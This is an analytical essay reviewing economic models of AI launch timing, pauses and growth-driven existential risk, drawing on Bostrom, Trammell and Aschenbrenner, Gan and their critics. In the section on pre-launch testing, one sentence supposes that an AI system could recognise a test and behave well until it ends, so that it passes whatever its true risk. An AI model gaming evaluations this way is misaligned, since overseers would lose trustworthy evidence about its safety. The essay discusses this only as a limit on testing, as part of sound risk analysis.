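This is a weighted average of the two extremes, and a higher discount rate moves it towards the impatient one. Impatience therefore speeds up the launch if 1 − 1/q is greater than P, which is true when

q > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r.

The change comes at q = 1.23 if the risk falls by 10% a year, but if it falls by only 1% a year, life after the launch must be about 3.4 times as good. When safety improves slowly, a patient person gains little by waiting and already accepts a high risk (about 70% when q is 2), while the extremely impatient person still accepts only 50%.

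The appendices to Bostrom's paper confirm this pattern. They give these best delays, in years:

| Discount rate | Risk of 50%, falling 10% a year, equal quality of life | Same risk, life twice as good | Risk of 80%, falling 1% a year, life twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 21.9 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 27.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 31.4 |

As the discount rate rises, the delay gets shorter in the middle column, where q is above 1.23, and longer in the last column, where q is below 3.4.

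Someone who expects AI to transform the economy would probably expect life to become at least a quarter better, so impatience will usually favour an earlier launch if safety is improving at a moderate rate. In the model, however, the improvement starts on the day of the launch. If new medicines and higher incomes took ten years to reach people, a very impatient person would have much less reason to hurry.

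### The old and the young

The average of 40 years combines people with very different prospects. The next table repeats the undiscounted case, with equal quality of life and a risk that falls by 10% a year. The figures are calculated from the formula and don't appear in Bostrom's paper.

| Years left | Launch at once if the risk is below | Best delay at a risk of 20% | Best delay at a risk of 50% |
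| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20 | 32% | none | 4.3 years |
| 8 | 54% | none | none |

Someone with eight years left should accept about four times as much risk as someone with 60 years left. Neither discounts the future, so the difference comes entirely from mortality.

These figures probably make young people seem too willing to launch early. The model assumes that each person's annual chance of dying is constant, but in reality it is tiny in youth and rises with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Waiting a year does not reduce this person's expected years of life, so they should keep waiting as long as safety is improving and their own death rate stays low.

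The same simplification affects the average. A hazard of 2.5% in a population of about 8.2 billion would mean some 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The case against a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and with a hazard of 0.76%, the formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but slowly at first, so the best delay at a risk of 20% would be around ten years instead of eight months. This rough correction applies to the version without discounting, but it suggests that Bostrom's shortest delays depend heavily on the constant hazard.

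### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, and those who are old or ill may not survive a long wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he reports this doesn't fully offset their lower life expectancy.

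The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that a life is complete at about seventy, so the young have the most to lose. This view would justify much longer delays. He rejects it, arguing that life seems complete by old age largely because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of remaining life in exchange for excellent health.

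Bostrom has a good case against the "full cup" argument for giving priority to the young, but there is another way to justify that priority. He judges how badly off people are by the lives they would have without AI. A prioritarian could instead judge by how lives actually turn out. If the launch fails, the worst-off people will be the children it kills, because they will have had the shortest lives. This prioritarian could therefore favour a later launch.

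### Fast to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, someone could launch superintelligence today, but Bostrom next separates the years before developers can build it from any pause between building and launching it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers finish the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

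In one scenario, developers reach this capability in five years, and the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year until then. Bostrom finds that the best pause is 3.6 months, by which point the risk is about 8%. If the developers can also speed up the first phase, they should skip it altogether and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch four years earlier, at a risk of about 10%.

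The strategy is dangerous if the pause might not happen. Developers who skip the first phase and then launch without pausing take the full 20% risk. Bostrom says the current AI leader is only a few months ahead, so a developer acting alone might lose its lead well before 1.3 years had passed. The rates are also his guesses. If having the finished system helped safety researchers less than he supposes, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

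Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or drive the work to less careful developers. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, making AI advance more abruptly afterwards. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Testing before launch

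Because nobody will know the true risk at launch, Bostrom adds a model in which the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, they update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

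Before any test, the average estimate is 50%. Leaving aside the effect of the safety work itself, one pass would lower it to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Instead of setting a fixed launch date, the best plan is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. It also helps less if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, since it could then pass regardless of the true risk.

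### Postponing forever

Present bias can make a developer abandon a planned delay, but Bostrom describes how it could also make people keep postponing a launch. They might agree to launch AI on a certain date, decide on the day that they would rather not risk dying yet, and do the same on every later date. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who decides to go in but hesitates at the edge because the water is cold. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain the swimmer's hesitation.

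Present bias speeds up the launch of AI if people think first of the immediate reward and delays it if they think first of the immediate danger.

Bostrom adds that endless delay is possible even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may prefer to wait some decades, and by then others will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about it where one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

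### The deal that kills 97% of people

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The launch-or-never model would then justify a plan that is certain to kill just under 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, but an equal chance of extinction seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it puts those generations at risk too, as with Jones's planner.

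One reply is that the 97% figure is only the threshold below which life expectancy rises, and that the later models lead to launches at much lower risks. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which applies at any level of risk. In expected deaths, launching at a 19% risk is equivalent to killing about 1.5 billion people for certain.

A better reply is that two acts can differ morally even when the numbers are equal. Deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and the certain plan also divides people into the dead and the very lucky, which matters to anyone who cares about equality. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on values that the model leaves out. Someone who uses them to defend the gamble should also consider other omitted values, including consent and the survival of humanity.

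### Longer life without superintelligence

The case for hurrying also weakens if medicine can extend life by other means. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for the launch if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, since most people now alive could then expect to survive the wait.

Even if other treatments raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 200, the acceptable risk under the undiscounted formula would fall from 19% to about 4%, and the best delay at a risk of 20% would be almost 16 years. Bostrom models several rates of safety progress in detail but does not estimate how likely such treatments are. He also leaves out cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Anyone who expected cryonics to work would lose less by waiting.

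Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. This argument is strong for an 80-year-old but much weaker for a 30-year-old, who can wait several decades for the treatments.

### What people want besides more years

People care about more than how many years they live, even when those years are adjusted for quality. Most also want their children to do well and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so they may roughly cancel out. He also suggests that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he hasn't done.

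That is a large omission even for someone who counts only existing people, because existing people have this wish. Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying by itself as one part of a more complicated morality. He adds that governments usually consider even less than his models include, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

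The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this defence too convenient. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the case for existing people first and leaving the rest for a future that may never come. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

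Haggstrom's strongest point is that most people would have no say in the launch, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. He thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom has answered a similar objection by saying that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but showing that people would gain from a launch doesn't give anyone permission to launch on their behalf.

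Haggstrom also fears that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify speed. He notes that it sometimes favours an immediate launch even when the risk is as high as 95%. A reader in a hurry could easily miss that this happens in the timing tables only when safety work achieves nothing and nobody discounts the future, and that Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

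### Counting people who might live later

Bostrom's best-known work reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took the impersonal view, and Bostrom now summarises it as showing that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. Future generations would lose only a small part of a potentially enormous future to a delay, but all of it to extinction.

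Binder's 2021 model makes it possible to compare the two views directly. With s for the yearly state risk, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is e^(−st) × (1 − p(t)), which is highest when the risk of the launch has fallen to

s/(s + r).

This is Bostrom's formula with s in place of m0, and with m1 and ρ set to zero. The two models differ mainly in whose death counts against waiting. If the risk starts at 20%, humanity should wait 29 years in the earlier example (where s is 0.1% a year and the acceptable risk is about 1%), compared with eight months in Bostrom's undiscounted case. If s is 1% a year, the wait is about eight years, so the impersonal view doesn't always require a very long delay.

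With Bostrom's constant death rate, about half of the people alive today would die during a 29-year wait for the launch, and average life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to about 690.

Many views fall between these positions. Suppose people now alive were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the same example, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. Discounting at 5% a year, the highest rate in Bostrom's tables, would lengthen the wait to only 3.8 years. In this case, even modest concern for future people delays the launch more than impatience does.

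## The argument that faster progress shortens the dangerous period

In Binder's model, humanity should often wait decades to launch AI, because only existential risk counts and safety work keeps lowering it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the investment firm Situational Awareness, comes close to the opposite conclusion about technology in general. It argues that people who want civilisation to last should usually want technology to advance faster, because the world then spends less time at each dangerous level. It also argues that richer societies will pay for more safety, but the argument about speed doesn't depend on that.

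### Counting risk by level instead of by year

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology the world has reached, written A. A level includes dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as the ability to make vaccines quickly. Instead of adding up the hazard year by year, one can then go through the levels in order, multiplying the hazard at each one by the time the world spends there. If technology advances at speed v, it crosses a small step dA in a time of dA/v, so

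cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A. Speed appears only in the denominator. Moving faster through any range of levels therefore lowers the risk from that range and leaves the rest unchanged.

For example, if crossing the dangerous levels takes 50 years and the hazard is 1% a year, the chance of survival is 61%. Crossing them twice as fast, in 25 years, raises the chance to 78%.

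A realistic acceleration may improve the chance of long-run survival only slightly. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, where the hazard today is 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points from a baseline of roughly 65%.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up temporarily doesn't help, because it removes a finite amount from an infinite total, but speeding up permanently might. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year divided by the level of technology, which is 1 today. If the level rises by 1 each century, catastrophe is certain. If it instead reaches 4 after one century, 9 after two, 16 after three and so on, cumulative risk adds up to 1, which gives a 37% chance of surviving forever.

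In this model, faster progress either lowers the chance of an eventual catastrophe or has no effect on it. *Book Review*, a commentary on an earlier draft, infers from this that someone who thinks growth is more or less inevitable, and doesn't know whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous, might as well speed it up.

Nothing in the argument shows that advanced technology will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, speeding it up to improve safety relies on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. The philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to the first version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, the early model assumed that consumption causes existential risks, though new technology more plausibly causes the worst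 ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the current model withstands this criticism. They are right about the argument for speed, because the hazard there depends directly on technology. Thorstad's broader complaint, that people mostly assert that a safe era will come without defending the claim, still applies to this part of the paper.

### Why permanent stagnation ends in catastrophe

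If technology permanently stops advancing at a level with any positive hazard, that hazard becomes constant, and the world cannot survive a constant hazard forever. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to 5% after three thousand years. Returning to an earlier, safer level wouldn't help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and with enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong. Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

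This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but a weak one against a pause. Ten more years at a hazard of 0.1% a year add one percentage point to cumulative risk. If the world will later introduce a technology with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the pause would offset this added risk by reducing that chance to 9.1%. Safety researchers might not achieve even that, but the certainty of catastrophe under permanent stagnation has no bearing on whether they can.

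*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay from a forum for people who study progress, accepts that standing still is dangerous and describes the choice as a "risk-risk tradeoff". It argues that people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut dangerous work down.

### A high peak ahead

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier work, suspected that the argument fails if the hazard is low now but will rise to a very high peak, as it might with advanced AI. Faster growth would then bring the world to that peak sooner.

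The change of variables shows that if the world is going to cross the peak in hazard anyway, and the peak's height doesn't depend on the speed of progress, crossing it faster is still safer in the long run. But the people alive at the time may well be worse off, for example if the next 20 years of progress carry a hazard of 0.1% a year, the following 20 years carry 2% a year, and the world is safe after that.

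| | Present speed | Twice the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving the next 20 years | 98% | 81% |
| Chance of surviving forever | 66% | 81% |

Someone who cares only about being alive in 20 years should want slower progress, while someone who cares about the long run should want it faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in their conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. On this argument, impatience about survival is a reason not to race, although an impatient person may also want the income and medicines that faster progress would bring.

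The commenter also proposed spending a larger share of resources on safety while leaving growth alone, which would flatten the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not object to this. They say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and they support well-targeted measures against existential risk that do little to slow general progress.

### When a catastrophe is coming anyway

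If catastrophe is certain in the long run, the speed of progress can affect only when it happens. A world that stops advancing when the hazard is 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average. If it advances quickly to a level where the hazard stays at 1% a year, it would last little more than a century on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way. The advice that one might as well speed up is therefore sound only for someone who cares solely about whether civilisation survives forever.

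The planner in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* cares about when a catastrophe happens. In one scenario, growth raises the yearly hazard towards a fixed ceiling, where it stays. When risk aversion is above 1, the planner accepts only a very low ceiling, however much AI speeds up economic growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats this problem as central to the value of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit him and Bostrom with noticing their basic point informally. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers what humanity gains if everything happens a year earlier. If humanity will end on a fixed date, it skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at its most advanced level, which could be a large gain. If humanity will end whenever technology reaches a certain level, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year. Ord argues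 that we know too little about which is true to be confident that advancing progress is good. He recommends either learning more about how progress affects extinction or changing which kinds of progress come first.

### Risk from each new invention

So far all the risk has been state risk, but new inventions also bring transition risk. Ten inventions that each carry a 5% risk of catastrophe leave a 60% chance of survival whether they take a decade or a century. If haste makes developers careless and raises each risk to 8%, the chance falls to 43%.

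Aschenbrenner's first draft did not let risk depend on how fast technology changes. *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series of critiques of that draft, explored what would happen if it did, and the later paper has a section on the question. In that section, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of technological change and ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to it. Dividing by v, as before, makes the total risk from crossing a given range proportional to v^(ζ−1).

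When ζ is 1, as Jones's models assume, speed does not affect cumulative risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk. If developers in the example double their speed and each invention's risk rises from 5% to 8%, ζ is about 1.7. If transition risk is the only kind, stopping altogether is always safest, since the remaining inventions never happen.

The world probably faces both kinds of risk. The next table combines the ten inventions with a state risk that lasts 50 years at the present speed. It assumes ζ is 1.7 and the world will eventually go through all ten inventions.

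| Yearly state risk | Survival at present speed | Survival at twice the speed | Safest speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 13% | 21% | 2.3 times the present |
| 1% | 36% | 34% | 1.2 times the present |
| 0.1% | 57% | 42% | 0.3 times the present |

If the yearly state risk is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, slowing down by about two-thirds is safest in this example and raises the chance of survival to 68%. The example does not estimate the true value of ζ, which nobody has measured.

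### The safest rate of growth

The December 2024 version of the paper was mostly about whether an acceleration raises or lowers the risk of an eventual catastrophe. It concluded that an acceleration usually lowers this risk, and raises it only if policy fails badly or speed itself is dangerous enough. A year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) described the problem as finding the growth rate that minimises risk, as in the last column of the table. They say this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high".

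The new version also argues more clearly against earlier studies that weigh growth against risk as though standing still were perfectly safe. Jones's basic choice, for example, is between a risky AI and a safe world without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that some dangerous technologies already exist and that further progress can help by bringing solutions sooner.

A passage from the new introduction, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why an intermediate rate of growth can be safest. If danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments, faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. As long as any state risk exists, the safest rate is above zero.

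The claim that the safest rate is positive is therefore a modest one, because it rules out only permanent stagnation. It doesn't show that the safest rate is higher than the present one. In the simple model behind the table, going slightly faster than today is safer only if

S > (ζ − 1) × T,

where S and T are the cumulative state risk and transition risk at today's speed. People who think existing dangers such as nuclear weapons are the main threat will usually find that this holds. People who expect most of the risk to come from introducing AI will find that it holds only if ζ is close to 1.

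Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that when growth is slower than the safest rate, speeding it up improves both consumption and survival, so the two don't conflict. Above that rate, Jones's question of how much risk to accept for extra growth applies again.

### Safeguards that keep their own timetable

The change of variables works only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x. Technology, A, makes the world more dangerous as it advances. The factor x represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, regardless of how fast technology advances, and it falls as 1/(1 + t)².

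Suppose two worlds both start with a hazard of 10% a decade and differ only in how fast technology grows. If it grows as the square root of 1 + t, with t in decades, the hazard falls fast enough for cumulative risk to be 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever is 82%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the safeguards can't keep up and catastrophe is certain.

Many real safeguards seem to depend partly on the passage of time rather than on technical progress. Passing laws and negotiating treaties take time, and faster computers do little to speed up either. A dangerous technology that arrives ten years early may therefore leave people exposed for ten extra years.

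*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes an assumption much like this about science as a whole. In its model, advancing science by a year adds a year to the dangerous period, as would happen if the danger began sooner but didn't end sooner. The paper calculates that faster science must therefore permanently cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% of its value to reduce extinction risk overall. That is much less demanding than eliminating the risk, but faster science doesn't necessarily achieve it.

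Speeding up some technologies and slowing others may lower risk more than changing the speed of them all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say, for example, that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than any general acceleration or slowdown.

Slower progress also leaves more time to learn about dangers, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns about a technology partly by using it more widely and partly by waiting. The firm can't reverse its actions, and it suffers less from any harm, or gains more from success, than society does. They find that the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This gives society the best guaranteed result whatever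 the firm privately learns. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to replace, so it should be easier to keep than a planned pause that people are tempted to abandon.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a dangerous technology can also become safe over time, but more slowly if people already use it on a large scale, so holding back gives researchers and institutions a better chance to fix it. The model assumes that a society that never adopts the technology faces no risk, a weakness it shares with the earlier work that Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize. If society faced a large enough risk even without the technology, the best speed limit would presumably be looser.

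### Speeding up AI alone

*AI acceleration*, a January 2026 newsletter essay subtitled "the solution to AI risk", applies the December 2025 paper directly to AI to explain why faster progress may be safer. But the paper's result about speed covers only the case where everything that affects the hazard accelerates equally. Accelerating AI alone changes the order in which technologies arrive, and the change of variables doesn't show whether the new order is safer.

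A supporter of faster AI could answer that AI will speed up every other technology, including protective ones, and that may eventually be true. But the world would first have to face the risk of the AI transition itself, with whatever safety methods existed by then. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, delaying AI by a year would add only 0.1 percentage points to cumulative risk.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also applies the model within AI, using AI capability as the level of technology. He considers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which guesses that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. He assumes that half of the hazard at full speed is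 state risk, from operating the current AI model, and half is transition risk, from building a stronger one.

If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7% stretches the period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument applied to AI, since the slower developer passes through the same levels but spends longer at each. When safety research does work, a similar slowdown with 25% of computing power reserved for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan tries ten versions of how safety research might help, and the reduction ranges from 15 to 71 percentage points.

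The timing of a pause also matters. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's guesses. At that rate, a month of research removes about 8.3% of all later risk. Early systems are much less dangerous than later ones, so the pause adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, while the research done during it removes 0.89. By Gan's equation, the early pause would still reduce total risk if a month of research removed only 0.2% of later risk. These numbers depend on guesses, but the margin for error is very wide.

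An early pause can help even if nobody learns anything during it. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the developer then crosses the more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, as long as transition risk rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the faster progress after the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe.

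Without any learning, a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer waits while running a very dangerous system. But much of the state risk in Gan's model comes from running the AI, so developers might be able to avoid much of this danger by turning it off, whereas humanity can't forget how to build nuclear weapons or engineer a virus. Turning the AI off would not remove the danger from stolen copies or rivals' systems.

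## The argument that richer societies buy more safety

Hurrying through dangerous levels of technology improves long-run survival only if safer levels follow. The argument about speed gives no reason to expect that, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument does. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should give up a growing share of their consumption for safety. The hazard rate could then rise while the world is fairly poor and fall once it is rich.

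Economists had already described this pattern for pollution. Industrialising countries first pollute their air and rivers and later pay to clean them up, so pollution plotted against income forms an upside-down U, which economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their version the existential risk Kuznets curve.

Aschenbrenner first developed the idea in a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. In its model, some people produce ordinary goods, others produce safety goods such as better locks for nuclear weapons, and scientists improve the technology for one or the other. The hazard rate is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and ε and β measure how strongly C and H affect the risk.

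If ε is smaller than β, growth makes the world safer even if the share of people working on safety never changes. If ε is somewhat larger, a fixed share makes catastrophe certain, but a rising share can prevent it. If ε is much larger and returns to research diminish quickly, catastrophe is certain whatever people do.

### How the planner chooses

The December 2024 version is simpler. A single planner acts for the world, and technology improves at a steady rate g whatever the planner does. The planner only chooses x, the fraction of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Consumption is therefore C = A × x, where A is the level of technology, and the world gives up the remaining fraction, 1 − x, for safety. This sacrifice includes money spent on detecting pandemics, but also the income people lose when a government bans a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

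δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. A 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard by about α%, and a 1% cut in consumption lowers it by about β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume α is positive, so new technology makes the world more dangerous unless society spends more on safety. They also assume β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if a society kept its consumption fixed and put all the gains from new technology into safety.

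Consuming 1% more raises welfare now in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption and γ is risk aversion. It also raises the hazard, which lowers expected future welfare in proportion to β × δ × V, where V is the expected discounted value of civilisation's whole future. When people are poor, the gain is larger than the loss even if they consume everything, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises by αg a year.

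With γ above 1, growth shrinks the gain and increases the cost. Once they are equal, the planner starts to cut x, and from then on keeps

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V.

Consumption still grows, but more slowly than technology, because the world gives up a larger share every year.

### Why survival depends on γ

The last equation can also be written as δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV). If γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so V levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking. The hazard then falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, so cumulative risk is finite and the world has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

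If γ is exactly 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1. V keeps rising, but only in proportion to time, so the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain in the long run. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is again certain. The planner is still choosing optimally in both cases, because people who keep valuing extra consumption this much prefer to accept some risk to get it.

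The British Treasury's value of 1 for γ therefore implies certain catastrophe in this model, while the 1.25 that its reviewers preferred allows survival. But at 1.25 the hazard would fall very slowly, eventually halving about every 310 years with the other values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, compared with 170 years when γ is 1.5.

Growth also has to stay fast. With the simulation's values and γ at 1.5, catastrophe is certain if technology keeps improving but grows only as the fourth power of time. Safety spending would still rise, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

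### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a discount rate of 2%, a γ of 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, which are standard values in economics. They set α to 1 and β to 2, so halving consumption would cut the hazard to a quarter. Year 0 is roughly 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is today. They choose δ̄ so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure from Stern's climate review.

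The planner starts paying for safety in about year 100, 25 years from now. By then, according to the model's equations, the hazard is just under 0.2% a year, and it takes another century to return to today's level. At that point the world is giving up about 70% of its possible consumption, but people still consume around three and a half times as much as they do now. The chance of surviving indefinitely, counted from today, is about 65%. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after safety spending has begun, so the dangerous period lasts for centuries.

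A sudden ten-year leap in technology gains 0.7 percentage points because it skips ten years in which the hazard is slightly above 0.1%. That removes 0.011 from cumulative risk, and 1.1% of 65% is about 0.7%. The planner isn't yet spending anything on safety in those years, so the gain comes entirely from less time at dangerous levels, not from the planner's growing willingness to pay.

This benefit is small, and other effects could easily cancel it, such as a one-off risk of just over 1% from advancing so quickly. The estimate also depends directly on the 0.1% hazard. With a tenth of that hazard, the gain would be about 0.1 percentage points.

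The effect of a temporary boom, after which technology returns to its old path, depends on whether safety spending has begun. Before then, a boom that makes technology 10% better raises the hazard by 10% while it lasts. Afterwards, the same boom lowers the hazard by about 2%, because the planner spends enough of the extra wealth on safety to more than offset the extra danger.

### Impatient planners

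The hazard eventually falls towards zero at any discount rate, as long as γ is above 1. Aschenbrenner stressed in his draft that this result does not depend on people having any particular concern for the distant future. Even someone quite selfish will pay more to stay alive as they grow richer.

The discount rate affects when the planner starts spending on safety. A more impatient planner places a lower value, V, on civilisation's future, so the danger has to grow larger before it justifies any sacrifice. In the long run, V approaches 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), so doubling the discount rate ρ halves it.

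Only the discount rate varies in the next table. The 2% row corresponds to the published simulation, and the other rows come from solving the same equations.

| Discount rate | Safety spending starts in | Highest yearly hazard | Chance of long-run survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3 years | 0.1% | 78% |
| 2% | 25 years | 0.2% | 65% |
| 4% | 47 years | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 75 years | 0.5% | 27% |

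Although the curve turns down for every planner in the table, the most impatient one will probably not survive the dangerous period. Lowering the discount rate from 2% to 1% improves survival almost twenty times as much as the ten-year leap does.

In this model, the planner can't choose how fast technology advances, so impatience can't speed it up. Impatience instead makes the planner develop the same technology with less care, which also counts as racing, even though no rival is involved.

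### Growth as a substitute for patience

People who worry about the distant future often try to persuade others to discount it less, as Parfit and Cowen did. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth can have some of the same effects without changing anyone's values. A permanent rise in the level of technology affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in the discount rate does.

The argument works well for safety spending. Once that spending has begun, doubling the level of technology reduces x by about a third with the simulation's values. Halving the discount rate eventually reduces x by about a quarter.

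In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, lowering the discount rate improves survival much more than raising technology by the same factor, although they write that the two changes have similar effects on survival too. Better technology makes people spend more on safety but also makes the world more dangerous. After both effects, doubling technology lowers the hazard by only 13%, whereas halving the discount rate lowers it by 43%. Technology would have to improve 16-fold to match that, which takes about 140 years at 2% growth. The ten-year leap improves technology by 22% and adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, while cutting the discount rate by the same factor, from 2% to about 1.6%, adds around 4 points.

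Growth still has a practical advantage over greater patience, since most governments already want growth and nobody knows how to halve a society's discount rate. But it provides only a small part of the survival benefit that greater patience would.

### Can money buy enough safety?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls Aschenbrenner's model "probably the best argument" for thinking that today's high risk is temporary. He still doubts that it succeeds, partly because the danger in the 2020 model comes from consumption. The results might not hold if the danger comes instead from technology, which people use to produce both ordinary goods and safety. In the 2024 version, the hazard depends directly on technology, and the curve can still appear even when every advance makes the world more dangerous.

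Thorstad's second objection still applies to the new version. Aschenbrenner assumed that a society can sharply reduce risk by moving people and research into safety. But sometimes more workers can't help without new technology, which may be dangerous too. Thorstad's example is asteroids. With today's technology, no amount of labour could make the world fully safe from a large impact. Researchers could develop ways to deflect asteroids, but someone could use the same methods to send one towards the Earth, so some of the people most worried about extinction oppose the research.

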